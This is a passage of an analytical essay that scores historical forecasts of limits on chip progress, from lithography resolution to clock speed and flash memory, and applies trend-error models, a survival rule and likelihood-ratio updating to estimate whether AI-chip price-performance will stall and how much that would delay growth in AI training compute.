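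A commenter on Nesov's essay argued that chip progress depends on exponentially growing research budgets, so price-performance might almost stop improving if chip sales level off. Nesov replied that the price-performance trend had lasted for decades even as its sources changed, and that research funded by the current boom could still produce better chips in the 2030s. The commenter's argument is plausible for chip factories and chip-printing machines, whose makers need large sales to recover their costs. If it's right, the estimate of 17 years for a halt in spending growth is too optimistic.

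Even if spending and price-performance stopped growing, a developer could still enlarge its largest training run by giving it more of the chips already in use. Raising that run's share of the world's annual AI computing capacity from 0.7% to 16% would increase training compute about 23-fold, which is roughly two years of growth at the current rate.

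## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table scores sixteen dated claims that a limit was near or had already arrived. "Quantity" shows whether the named measure stopped or slowed as predicted, and "conclusion" shows whether what the forecaster inferred from that was right. A dash means there was no conclusion to check.

| Made | Predicted limit | Kind | What happened | What got round it | Quantity | Conclusion |
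|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Transistors per square centimeter: 10–100 million | Method | Over 1.2 billion by 2015 | Lower voltages | Wrong | – |
| 1975 | Components per chip: annual doubling ends about 1980 | Method | It ended at once | Nothing | Mostly right | Right |
| Late 1970s | Features printed with light: 1.44 microns | Method | 0.75 microns by 1987 | Larger lenses, better resists | Wrong | Wrong |
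| 1994 | Features printed with light: 0.20 microns | Method | Finer lines by the early 2000s | New lasers, larger lenses | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1995 | Average memory access: five cycles by about 2003 | Method | About three in 2010 | Better caches, stalled clocks | Wrong | Mostly wrong |
| 1995 | Wiring: taller wires and extra layers soon stop helping | Method | Up to 16 layers by 2014 | Copper, repeaters | Partly right | Mixed |
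| 1997 | Disk density: 36 gigabits per square inch | Method | 2,130 by 2025 | New recording methods | Wrong | – |
| 1998 | Gate insulator: 1.6 nm in 2002 | Method | Stopped at 1.2 nm in 2003 | A new material | Mostly right | Wrong |
| 2001 | Heat per area: existing designs impractical by 2010 | Physics | Clock speeds stalled in 2004 | Several cores per chip | Right | Right |
| 2004 | Wire insulator: *k* below 2.5 too expensive | Cost | 2.55–3.00 in 2015 | Air gaps | Right | Right |
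| 2008 | Half-pitch in one exposure with 193 nm light: 37 nm | Physics | 38 nm | Multiple exposures | Right | – |
| 2009 | Flash memory: technical limit before 2020 | Method | Flat cells stopped near 15 nm | Stacked cells | Partly right | Right |
| 2012 | Flash memory: flat cells much slower at 6.5 nm | Method | Flat cells never got that small | Stacked cells | Untested | Wrong |
| 2015 | Gate length: stops at about 10 nm by 2021 | Cost | Gate spacing nearly stopped, at 45–50 nm | Shorter circuit cells | Partly right | Wrong |
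| 2022 | Training compute: 11-fold annual growth ends within three years | Cost | About 5-fold growth | Larger budgets | Right | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | GPU performance per dollar: peaked about 2018 | Method | Rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 | A new chip generation | Wrong | Too early |

Of the fifteen quantities with a verdict, six are right or mostly right, three are partly right and six are wrong. The conclusions did worse, with only four of twelve right. Even in the eight of those twelve cases where the limit arrived at least in part, only four conclusions were right.

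The 1995 wiring forecast was only partly right because the number of wiring layers kept growing. The 2001 industry roadmap planned for 11 layers by 2016, but *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) already reported up to 16.

Forecasts of progress need the same treatment:

| Made | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Ultraviolet gas lasers take production toward 0.25 microns | They went well below it |
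| 1997 | EUV ready for factories in 2004 | First products in 2019 |
| 2001 | 45 nm chips with a new gate insulator in about 2007 | On time |
| 2001 | Clock speed of 28.8 GHz in 2016 | Under 4.5 GHz |
| 2001 | Wire insulator with a *k* of 1.8 in 2016 | 2.55–3.00 in 2015 |
| 2008 | Heat-assisted disks in 2009 | 2023 |
| 2009 | Disk storage under $3 per terabyte in 2020 | About $15 in 2025 |
| 2014 | Disk density of 10,000 gigabits per square inch by 2025 | 2,130 |

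Six of the eight promises failed, a higher failure rate than for the limits. In 2016 the supercomputing expert Marc Snir told the journalist Tim Cross that the industry roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade, and that innovations had arrived years late or not at all (Cross, in *Double, double, toil and trouble*).

### Limits of a method failed most often

All six wrong quantities are limits of a method. If the six failures had fallen at random among the fifteen scored forecasts, the chance of all six landing among the ten limits of a method would be

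(10 choose 6) / (15 choose 6) = 210 / 5,005 ≈ 4%.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often recognize that a limit came from the method only after someone has found another method. A fairer test would classify each forecast by what people knew when it was made. One way is to separate the numbers in the calculation that are fixed by nature from those that describe current machines or practices. Engineers could change every number behind the 1.44 micron limit, but not the factor of 0.25 behind the 37 nm limit.

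The same difference appears within a single case, the estimates for the gate insulator. In the 1990s, the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* put the shortest workable transistor channel at about 100 nm, assuming an insulator 3 nm thick to avoid tunneling. Intel later put the minimum thickness at 1.6 nm by accepting more tunneling. Only the Bell Laboratories figure of 1.2 nm, which did not depend on how much leakage designers would tolerate, proved correct.

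Physical limits have held up well partly because hardware rarely comes near them. Markov found that engineers can often work around a deployed technology's limits, while limits on energy and power derived from first principles are very loose. Two such first-principles calculations implied that Moore's law could last another 150 and 600 years, when the industry roadmap projected 10 to 20.

Markov did find one reasonably tight limit, published by David Fisher in 1988, on how much parallel hardware can speed up a calculation. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in *t* steps a processor can receive results only from others within a distance proportional to *t*. In *d* dimensions there are about *t*^*d* of them, each of which has done at most *t* steps of work. A calculation that takes *T* steps on one processor therefore needs at least about

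t = T^(1 / (d + 1))

steps in parallel, ignoring constant factors. For a trillion steps, that is 10,000 on a flat chip and 1,000 in a fully three-dimensional one. A stack of a few layers gets much less than that tenfold gain. No cleverer circuit can avoid this limit, but it restricts how quickly a single calculation finishes, not how many calculations a data center can do at once.

Forecasts of cost limits did well in the table, with two right and one partly right, but other cost forecasts have failed. Cross reported an estimate that a factory for 5 nm chips could cost more than $16 billion, nearly a third of Intel's annual revenue, and quoted an analyst who said that "from an economic standpoint, Moore's law is over." TSMC began volume production of 5 nm chips in 2020. The comparison used only Intel, whose revenue had grown just 2% in four years, and AI developers have since brought far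 more money into the industry.

### Quantities without a substitute

Some limits held because designers had no replacement for the quantity being limited. A chip has to get rid of its heat, and a DRAM cell has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it. In other cases, designers had alternatives. They could print chips with a lens aperture other than 0.167, and they could build a transistor with any insulator that controlled the channel.

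A constraint can hold exactly while a forecast based on it fails. Disk makers far exceeded the density limit predicted in 1997 without violating the thermal constraint behind it, and DRAM makers kept shrinking cells without reducing the charge they stored. Processor designers had fewer options, and clock speed was the main thing they could give up.

Whether a substitute exists also depends on when the limit arrives. CMOS was available as a substitute when heat became a limit in the 1980s, but nothing comparable was ready in the 2000s. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster needed to know whether another type of circuit was close to production, not just that heat was a physical constraint.

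### Slowing was commoner than stopping

The gate insulator stopped getting thinner, flat flash cells stopped shrinking, and single exposures with 193 nm light stopped getting finer. Each of these measures belongs to one material or one way of making something. Broader measures mostly slowed:

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Years for a tenfold gain, before and after |
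|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 41% | 2.5% | 6.6 → 93 |
| Disk density | 100% | 8.5% | 3.3 → 28 |
| DRAM | 59% (bits per chip) | 7% (bits per area) | 5.0 → 34 |
| Logic density | 41% | 7% (TSMC's plan to 2028) | 6.6 → 34 |
| Training compute | 11-fold | 5-fold | 1.0 → 1.4 |

For someone planning ten years ahead, a 2.5% annual increase in clock speed is practically no increase, while growth in training compute has hardly slowed. Cross's statement that "Moore's law has not hit a brick wall" is therefore compatible with a very large loss of progress.

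The table may also understate how often progress stops, because a broad measure combines many sources of improvement. When one source runs out, the measure keeps growing, but more slowly, so it may not show that a forecaster was right about that source ending.

### When a broader measure hides a loss

After a narrow measure of hardware progress stops improving, people usually start quoting a broader one. They replaced clock speed with total operations per second, and the density of a memory chip with the capacity of a stack of chips. Whether the change hides a loss depends on what the buyer needs and what the replacement hardware costs.

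Stacked flash was a real substitute because its cost per bit kept falling, whereas most of the growth in high-bandwidth memory required customers to spend more. Extra processor cores made up for stalled clock speeds when running neural networks, but not when running programs whose steps have to happen in order. A chart of total operations shows the gain from extra cores but not which programs failed to benefit.

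A measure can also become less important without anyone being worse off. In its 2020 roadmap, the industry expected that by the time lithography reached its limits, stacked devices might mean that resolution was no longer a major constraint. EDACafe (2020) reported that the main problems would then be cost, defects and the share of chips that work. According to the roadmap, cheaper EUV patterning could also reduce the benefit of moving to 450 mm wafers. Semiconductor Engineering reported that a panelist at a 2014 industry meeting had already doubted that move, saying that about 80% of a wafer's cost came from machines that process it by area, so a larger wafer would save little. If the industry stays with smaller wafers, that won't show that larger ones were impossible.

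### Scores kept by interested parties

In 1996, *Scientific American* asked the chip-industry analyst G. D. Hutcheson and his father to argue that Moore's law would continue. About two decades later, Hutcheson gave his own record on the subject as 38 to 0 (Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*).

Hutcheson doesn't list the 38 forecasts or explain what would have counted as a loss. If the question each time was whether Moore's law had died, he could win even when a predicted limit arrived on schedule. The gate insulator stopped shrinking and clock speeds stalled, but transistor counts kept rising. By that test, both cases would count as wins for him, although the engineers who predicted those limits were largely right.

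He still usefully notes that in 1996 people cited factories costing $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion as evidence that a barrier was close. By the time he looked back, factories cost about ten times as much and the industry was still building them.

Counting near misses as correct can also produce an impressive score. Luu's *futurist predictions* examines the often repeated claim that 86% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions came true. Supporters counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score is 78%. An error of a year or two matters much more when a limit is supposedly three years away than in a forecast of distant technology.

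### Famous failures and forgotten successes

People like to retell failed forecasts. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* lists predicted barriers at 1 micron, 100 nm and 10 nm and concludes that all "proved to be wrong." Whether the 10 nm prediction was wrong depends on which dimension it refers to, because neighboring gates on the most advanced chips are still 45 to 50 nm apart.

At the 2014 meeting, another panelist recalled charts from about 2004 that projected a falling yield, or share of working chips, with every node. Five nodes later, 28 nm chips had good yields, partly because manufacturers cut the defects in each layer and added layers more slowly than the charts assumed. The article about the meeting also mentions an accurate warning, a 1999 Intel chart of rising heat per area, but only to explain why someone else's forecast of 30 GHz failed.

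Accurate warnings are easy to miss because they become ordinary design rules. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* gives several examples. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained why threshold voltages could not keep falling and judged that leakage would not be much of a problem until 2004, the year clock speeds stalled. A standard textbook from 1995 warned that power was becoming the dominant concern in CMOS and that no new technology seemed to be "around the corner" to relieve it. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, wrote that chip power would rise "precipitously" below the 100 nm generation. None of the three is in the scored table, and adding them would improve the record of limit forecasts.

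The comment concludes that engineers saw these problems long before they became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find solutions. That fits the table, where forecasters did better on quantities than on conclusions.

Predicted end dates for Moore's law have not always moved later, despite a joke quoted by Cross that the number of people predicting its death doubles every two years. In 1999 the roadmap predicted a wall at 100 nm by 2005, and two years later it changed the date to 2003. Iwai (2009) expected engineers to keep shrinking transistors for several more generations, or 20 to 30 years, until 2029 to 2039. Iwai (2018), in *Impact of electron device miniaturization on computing and world after the end*, expected the limit in about ten years, around 2028. NISTEP, a Japanese government research institute, described a similar view that silicon devices would stop developing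 between 2020 and 2030, based on how few atoms fit across the thinnest working films. It's too early to score these dates, but they have held up better than the joke implies.

### The cases are not independent

All the cases come from one industry, and many share a cause with another case. The clock stall of 2004 confirmed the warning about heat, postponed the memory wall and made slow wires less of a problem. Stacked cells determined the outcome of both flash forecasts. The two failed optical forecasts concern successive versions of the same machines. If they count as one, the chance that all the failures would be among the limits of a method rises from 4% to about 6%, and merging other related cases would change it again.

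The chip industry was also unusually well funded. Each generation of chips earned enough to pay for research on the next, so engineers could try several ways around a limit at once. Someone who applies this record to a technology with fewer customers will probably overestimate how many limits engineers can overcome. Henderson cites the historian Edward Constant's account of aircraft engineers who, by contrast, used basic physics to predict the limits of the piston engine, which jets later replaced.

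### A law whose measure kept changing

Moore's law, the standard evidence against limit forecasts, has been several different predictions. In a 2006 history of the law, Ethan Mollick argues that it seemed so accurate because its definition changed along with the industry. It began as a claim about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Later versions tracked the density of memory chips, the number of transistors on processors, and even processor speed.

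Mollick tested the memory version on 43 DRAM chips that entered volume production between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. A curve that doubled every 26 months explained 76% of the variation in transistors per square millimeter. Mollick describes this as 31% improvement a year, but at 31% compounded annually, density would take 31 months to double. The two figures agree only if 31% is a continuous rate, which is equivalent to about 36% compounded annually.

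Over 18 years, doubling every 26 months gives a 317-fold increase, doubling every two years gives 512-fold, and the popular 18-month version gives 4,096-fold. A forecast could therefore be off by a factor of 13 and still match some version of Moore's law.

The early graphs were selective as well. Moore plotted only circuits that were close to the most complex that factories could make, and he left out 1965 to 1968 because he could find hardly any such circuits. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph with a label that dropped this restriction, so it appeared to show steady growth in the complexity of chips generally. The graph would not have shown a limit that affected most products but not the most complex ones.

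### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasters warn of a limit in the hope that engineers will find a way past it. The 2001 ITRS roadmap warned that most known technologies would approach or reach their limits within 10 to 15 years, and in the same passage called for engineers to identify and test possible replacements early. It urged an early start because research begun in the 1940s had led to the standard silicon transistor, but the industry built on that transistor did not take off until the late 1960s. A warning five years before the limit may be too late to prompt a new device, though it can still prompt a new material or circuit design.

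Competition can also make a limit forecast wrong. Henderson cites studies of iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, all of which improved sharply once a rival technology appeared. Gas lighting improved enough to nearly bankrupt Edison's young electric company.

Forecasts can also fulfill themselves. Clayton Christensen, who studied disk drives, found that when a company predicted a component's limit, it moved resources to competing technologies, and the component then stopped improving at that company. Henderson similarly argues that if X-rays had replaced light in lithography on schedule, historians could have attributed the change to the wavelength of light, and the 1.44 micron limit would have looked like a physical one. Some of the forecasts marked "right" in the table may have fulfilled themselves in this way. Flash makers stopped shrinking flat cells at about 15 nm when they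 switched to stacking, so nobody knows how much smaller the cells could have become.

Optimistic forecasts work the same way. Mollick describes how competition between American and Japanese firms held memory makers to the pace of Moore's law. A company that fell behind lost its customers, but trying to jump ahead was also risky. Most American firms used new techniques for the 64-kilobit memory chip and ran into delays, while Japanese firms upgraded their previous design and reached the market almost two years earlier.

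The 1.44 micron forecast did not become self-fulfilling, because companies disagreed. IBM bet on X-rays, while Nikon and Canon kept improving their lenses. Today only ASML makes EUV machines, and a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. If they all came to believe that a technology had reached its limit, probably nobody else could afford to prove them wrong.

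## How much weight to give a claim that a ceiling is near

A forecaster who hears that AI chips are about to stop improving needs to estimate how likely the claim is to be right and how long a delay it would cause. They can first estimate the likelihood from how long similar trends have lasted, then adjust it based on the engineering argument for the claim.

### Extrapolation with error bars

A forecaster can extend a trend and still state how large an error to expect. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the inflation-adjusted costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted the formulas to the data up to then, and compared the forecasts with later costs.

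In a general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law made slightly better forecasts, but the two give similar ones because production usually grows exponentially.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected an error of a factor of 2 for 2020 and more than 5 for 2030.

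Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth with a simple model:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

The shocks add up, so a technology that falls behind its trend doesn't tend to catch up. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes,

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the typical size of a shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average yearly change, and it dominates in long forecasts from short records.

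They tested the model with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, covering 53 technologies. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The calculations below include their correction for this.

In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over 38 years, with a *K* of 0.24. A ten-year forecast would be a 148-fold fall, with a 95% range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. That range spans two orders of magnitude, even though transistor cost is one of the steadiest trends in technology.

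The disk slowdown that began in 2010 is a fair test of Farmer and Lafond's method. By 2014, disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. Based on their figures for hard disks, the 95% range after four years is a factor of six or seven above or below the trend, so the actual price was just outside it.

Clock speed is a harder test for the model. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 had thirty years of data showing 41% growth a year, with the variation that Farmer and Lafond found typical of technologies improving that fast. Under the model, the chance of growth as slow as what followed would have been about 4% over the next five years and well under 1% over the next twenty.

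The model did badly because it can't represent a ceiling. In the model, a stall is a run of bad luck, after which growth resumes at the old rate. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that they didn't model breaks in trend, though their forecast errors include the effects of breaks that occurred in their data. They also dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled could have been dropped for the same reason, so their sample probably understates how often trends end.

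The same calculation for AI chips, using price-performance growth of 1.4-fold a year and fifteen years of data, gives a 4 to 5% chance of no net improvement over the next five years. This is best treated as a low estimate.

Experts' ranges may be less reliable than those from trend models. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checked both kinds of forecast against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both methods underestimated progress for nearly every technology. Energy technologies had strong policy support in those years, so forecasts for chips may not err in the same direction. But how often the experts' ranges missed is still a good reason to widen any range an expert gives.

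### How long a trend will last

A survival rule estimates directly when a trend will end. If a trend has lasted *T* years and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

T / (T + t)

A trend that has lasted 20 years has a 20 / 25, or 80%, chance of lasting another five.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derived this formula from Laplace's older rule, which estimates the chance of an event from its past frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After a decade without an earthquake, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade if the decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if it counts as ten yearly trials. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one-half, which is what the survival rule gives for *T* = *t* = 10.

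In 2003, clock speeds had been rising for about thirty years. The rule would have given a 30 / 35, or 86%, chance of five more years of growth, but growth ended the following year. Using the rule at all would have been a mistake, though this one miss doesn't prove it, since an 86% forecast should fail about one time in seven.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Caves (2008) concludes that people should use the survival rule only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale. He was criticizing the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had applied the rule to everything from Broadway plays to the human species. Once someone knows how old a thing is, any prediction has to come from what they believe about how long such things last. The rule is correct only if they believe that the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to that age.

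He gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who won the World Series in 1917 and not again until 2005. In 1996, Gott's rule implied a 10% chance that they would win by 2005, whereas giving every team an equal chance each year implied 26%.

The limit on clock speed did have a time scale in 2003, because engineers already had a good idea of when leakage would stop them from lowering the voltage. Anyone who knew this should have given it far more weight than the preceding thirty years of improvement.

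*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* compares the rule with the runs of Broadway shows and finds a poor fit overall. The fit is closer for shows that have already run a long time, if a few exceptionally long runs are left out. The curve fitted to those shows implies an 86% chance that something 20 years old lasts another five years, compared with 80% under the rule.

The answer also depends on when the forecaster takes the trend to have begun, and the rule gives no basis for choosing a start date. Epoch AI's data on graphics chips start in 2006, which makes *T* 20. Counting from about 1940, when modern computing began its rapid growth, gives a 5% chance that the trend ends within five years, while counting from 2020, when the price-performance of Nvidia's AI chips settled into slower growth, gives 45%.

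*Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* warns that Laplace's rule usually overstates the chance of something that has never happened, and recommends looking at comparable cases instead. For chips there are a few. Clock speed, disk density, DRAM density and logic density each grew quickly for roughly thirty years before slowing sharply, which makes four slowdowns in about 120 years of growth. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for repeated events then gives

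1 − (1 + 5/120)^−4 ≈ 15%

as the chance of a sharp slowdown within five years. This is probably somewhat high, because these four measures came to mind precisely because they slowed.

### Combining several outside views

Each of these estimates is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar things have behaved. An inside view is based on the causes at work in the particular case. In the forum post *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser uses clock speed to contrast the two. The outside-view forecast was that the trend would probably survive the next change of technology, because it had survived several already. The inside-view forecast was that heat would become a problem around 2005, because energy use per operation was falling too slowly.

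Muehlhauser recommends combining several outside views, weighted by how relevant each seems, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. He suggests that people stop saying "the outside view", because the phrase hides the choice of comparison. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complains that everyone who takes an outside view picks a different set of similar cases and gets a different answer. The estimates for AI chips, which range from 4% to 45%, support that complaint.

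Combining forecasts helps less when they share their errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when Moore's law predicts too much progress, Wright's law usually does too, and by a similar amount, so a forecaster gains little by consulting both. The survival rule and the count of past slowdowns are not fully independent either, but they do allow for a trend to end.

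One reader of Muehlhauser's post asked whether his clock speed example was hindsight. Muehlhauser had a researcher check, who found that the industry knew progress might stall between 2003 and 2005 but could not find anyone who had predicted that it would. So the inside view at the time justified a much higher probability of a stall, but not certainty.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that growth in AI chips' price-performance ends within five years, which is the survival rule's answer for a 20-year trend. Then an engineer warns that a ceiling is near. The warning matters only to the extent that engineers are more likely to give it when the end really is near:

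new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the end is near / chance of the warning if it is not)

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. If the warning is 1.5 times as likely when the end is near, the odds become 1.5 to 4, or 27%. If it is four times as likely, they become 4 to 4, or 50%. The table repeats this for the two other starting dates:

| Trend counted from | Chance before the warning | After a weak warning (1.5×) | After a strong warning (4×) |
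|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 2006 | 20% | 27% | 50% |
| 2020 | 45% | 55% | 77% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the ratios. In the scored cases, four of the twelve conclusions that forecasters drew from a limit proved right. If a fifth of such conclusions would have come true without any warning, the right ratio for a typical warning was roughly 2.

A warning deserves a weight of only 1.5 when people would probably have given it even if no ceiling were near. Engineers have warned about limits in almost every decade since the 1970s, including the decades of fastest progress. The 1.44 micron forecast deserves this low weight because optical lithography wasn't slowing down at the time, and steppers with larger lenses were already on sale or about to be.

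Three things could justify a ratio of 4. The first is that no substitute is close to production. A long list of laboratory candidates is weak evidence that a substitute will arrive, since so many new memory technologies have failed. The heat warnings of the early 2000s met this condition, because chipmakers had no replacement for CMOS.

Measured slowing is also evidence that a ceiling is near, if it lasts. Bad years come in runs even when a trend is intact, so a year or two of slow growth is weak evidence. The price-performance of AI chips, for example, nearly stalled until mid-2024 and then recovered. DRAM has improved slowly for much longer, through several generations of chips, which is far stronger evidence.

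The third is agreement among people who would profit if progress continued. Intel marketed its processors on their clock speed, so its engineers had little to gain by calling heat a crisis. Jensen Huang's statement that Moore's law was dead is weaker evidence, because Nvidia sells an alternative to waiting for better transistors. TSMC's plan to raise logic density by only 23% in three years is strong evidence, because customers would pay for more. But the plan concerns density, and a chip's price-performance can still improve in other ways.

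For clock speed in 2003, the survival rule gives a 14% chance of an end within five years. A ratio of 4 raises that to 40%, and a ratio of 10, for someone who understood the leakage problem well, raises it to 62%. The example shows that a forecaster could have taken the warning seriously without treating every earlier warning the same way. It doesn't prove that the method works, because it's easy to pick good ratios after the event.

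Repeating a warning doesn't make it stronger evidence. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of 3.4 and raise the probability that a ceiling is near from 20% to 46%. But when several magazines reported in 2016 that transistors were about to stop shrinking, they were all describing the same roadmap, so a forecaster should have counted their reports as one warning.

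Good news changes the odds in the same way. If a new chip generation that doubles performance per dollar is half as likely when a ceiling is near as when it isn't, seeing one lowers the probability that a ceiling is near from 20% to 11%.

### From a probability to a delay

The effect on an AI timeline is the chance that chips stop improving multiplied by the delay if they do. A halt today would delay a 1,000-fold increase in training compute by a little over a year if training budgets keep growing 3.5-fold a year, and by more than five years if they grow 1.7-fold. A halt at some point in the next five years would do less damage. If it came after two and a half years, the delays would be about six months and 3.7 years, and the expected delays would be:

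| Chance that chips stop improving | Budgets grow 3.5-fold a year | Budgets grow 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 month | 9 months |
| 27% | 2 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 22 months |

When budgets grow quickly, a strong warning delays the forecast by only about a month more than a weak one, and a forecaster would do better to study something else. When budgets grow more slowly, the difference is almost a year. By comparison, the spending slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modeled delays AI that can do month-long tasks by four years, so even a 27% chance of that slowdown adds more than a year to the expected delay.

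An expected delay can mislead because it averages two outcomes and matches neither. If budgets grow slowly and there is a 27% chance that a ceiling is near, the 1,000-fold increase arrives in either 7.4 years or about 11. The most likely date doesn't change, but the chance of a much later one rises. A planner who needs to be ready for the earlier date should ignore the average. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web tool that converts any path of computing power into a forecast of AI agents' abilities, so a reader can run the two cases separately.

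These figures are for a complete halt, but broad measures of hardware have usually slowed rather than stopped. If budgets grow slowly, a fall in hardware growth from 1.49-fold to 1.2-fold a year would cause about 40% as much delay as a complete halt starting at the same time.

### Can past survival say anything about physics?

A long run of progress doesn't move a physical limit further away. In 1997, for example, the success of earlier disks gave a disk maker no reason to think that magnetic grains would resist heat. So when someone can calculate the distance to a limit, that calculation should replace the survival rule, as Caves recommends.

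Physical limits are unlikely to stop AI chips from becoming more efficient within the next five years, though manufacturing methods or costs still could. Ho and colleagues' study of CMOS efficiency estimated the ceiling at about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. At the pace they measured, efficiency would rise about eightfold between 2023 and 2031. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ceiling is that low is about 2%, or about 14% if reading memory keeps using as much energy as it does now.

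### Each way around a limit costs more

Engineers have kept Moore's law going with a growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is an increase of 6 to 7% a year over about 45 years.

If every advance costs more than the last, the risk that a trend will end may be rising. This is a serious objection to the survival rule, under which each year that a trend survives makes it less likely to end in the next.

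Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the study, finds the result unsurprising. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. By comparison, a research effort about 25 times as large, the commentary's figure, looks modest. That is a fair point about how productive the researchers are, but AI forecasts depend on the percentage by which chips improve, which is what Bloom and colleagues measured.

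Whether the rising cost stops progress depends on income. An industry whose sales grow faster than 7% a year can pay for the extra researchers without spending a larger share of its revenue on them, and AI companies' investment has been growing about ten times as fast. Researchers are only part of the cost, though, because factories and equipment have also become more expensive. The objection would become much stronger if AI spending leveled off, which is also when a halt in chip progress would cause the longest delay. A forecaster should therefore not treat a leveling off in spending and a halt in chip progress as independent risks.

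### Could AI design better chips?

AI systems might do some of this research. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI takes over design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run better AI. If AI can supply research effort cheaply, the 18-fold increase matters less, and future progress may exceed past trends.

AI probably can't improve transistors much within five years, because a new manufacturing process takes at least that long to develop, and much of that time goes to building equipment, running test wafers and finding defects. AI could improve circuit layouts and chip software sooner, because engineers can test those largely on computers.

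AI could also make a chip ceiling matter less. Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, compared with about two from better chips of the current kind. The larger number is very uncertain because it rests partly on a comparison between AI training and human learning. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that if researchers as well as computing power drive better algorithms, a compute slowdown delays AI progress less, as long as the research workforce, human or AI, keeps growing.

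Both effects should lower the estimated delay, but it's hard to say by how much. If AI were already speeding up chip manufacturing, new nodes should be arriving more often, but they are arriving less often.
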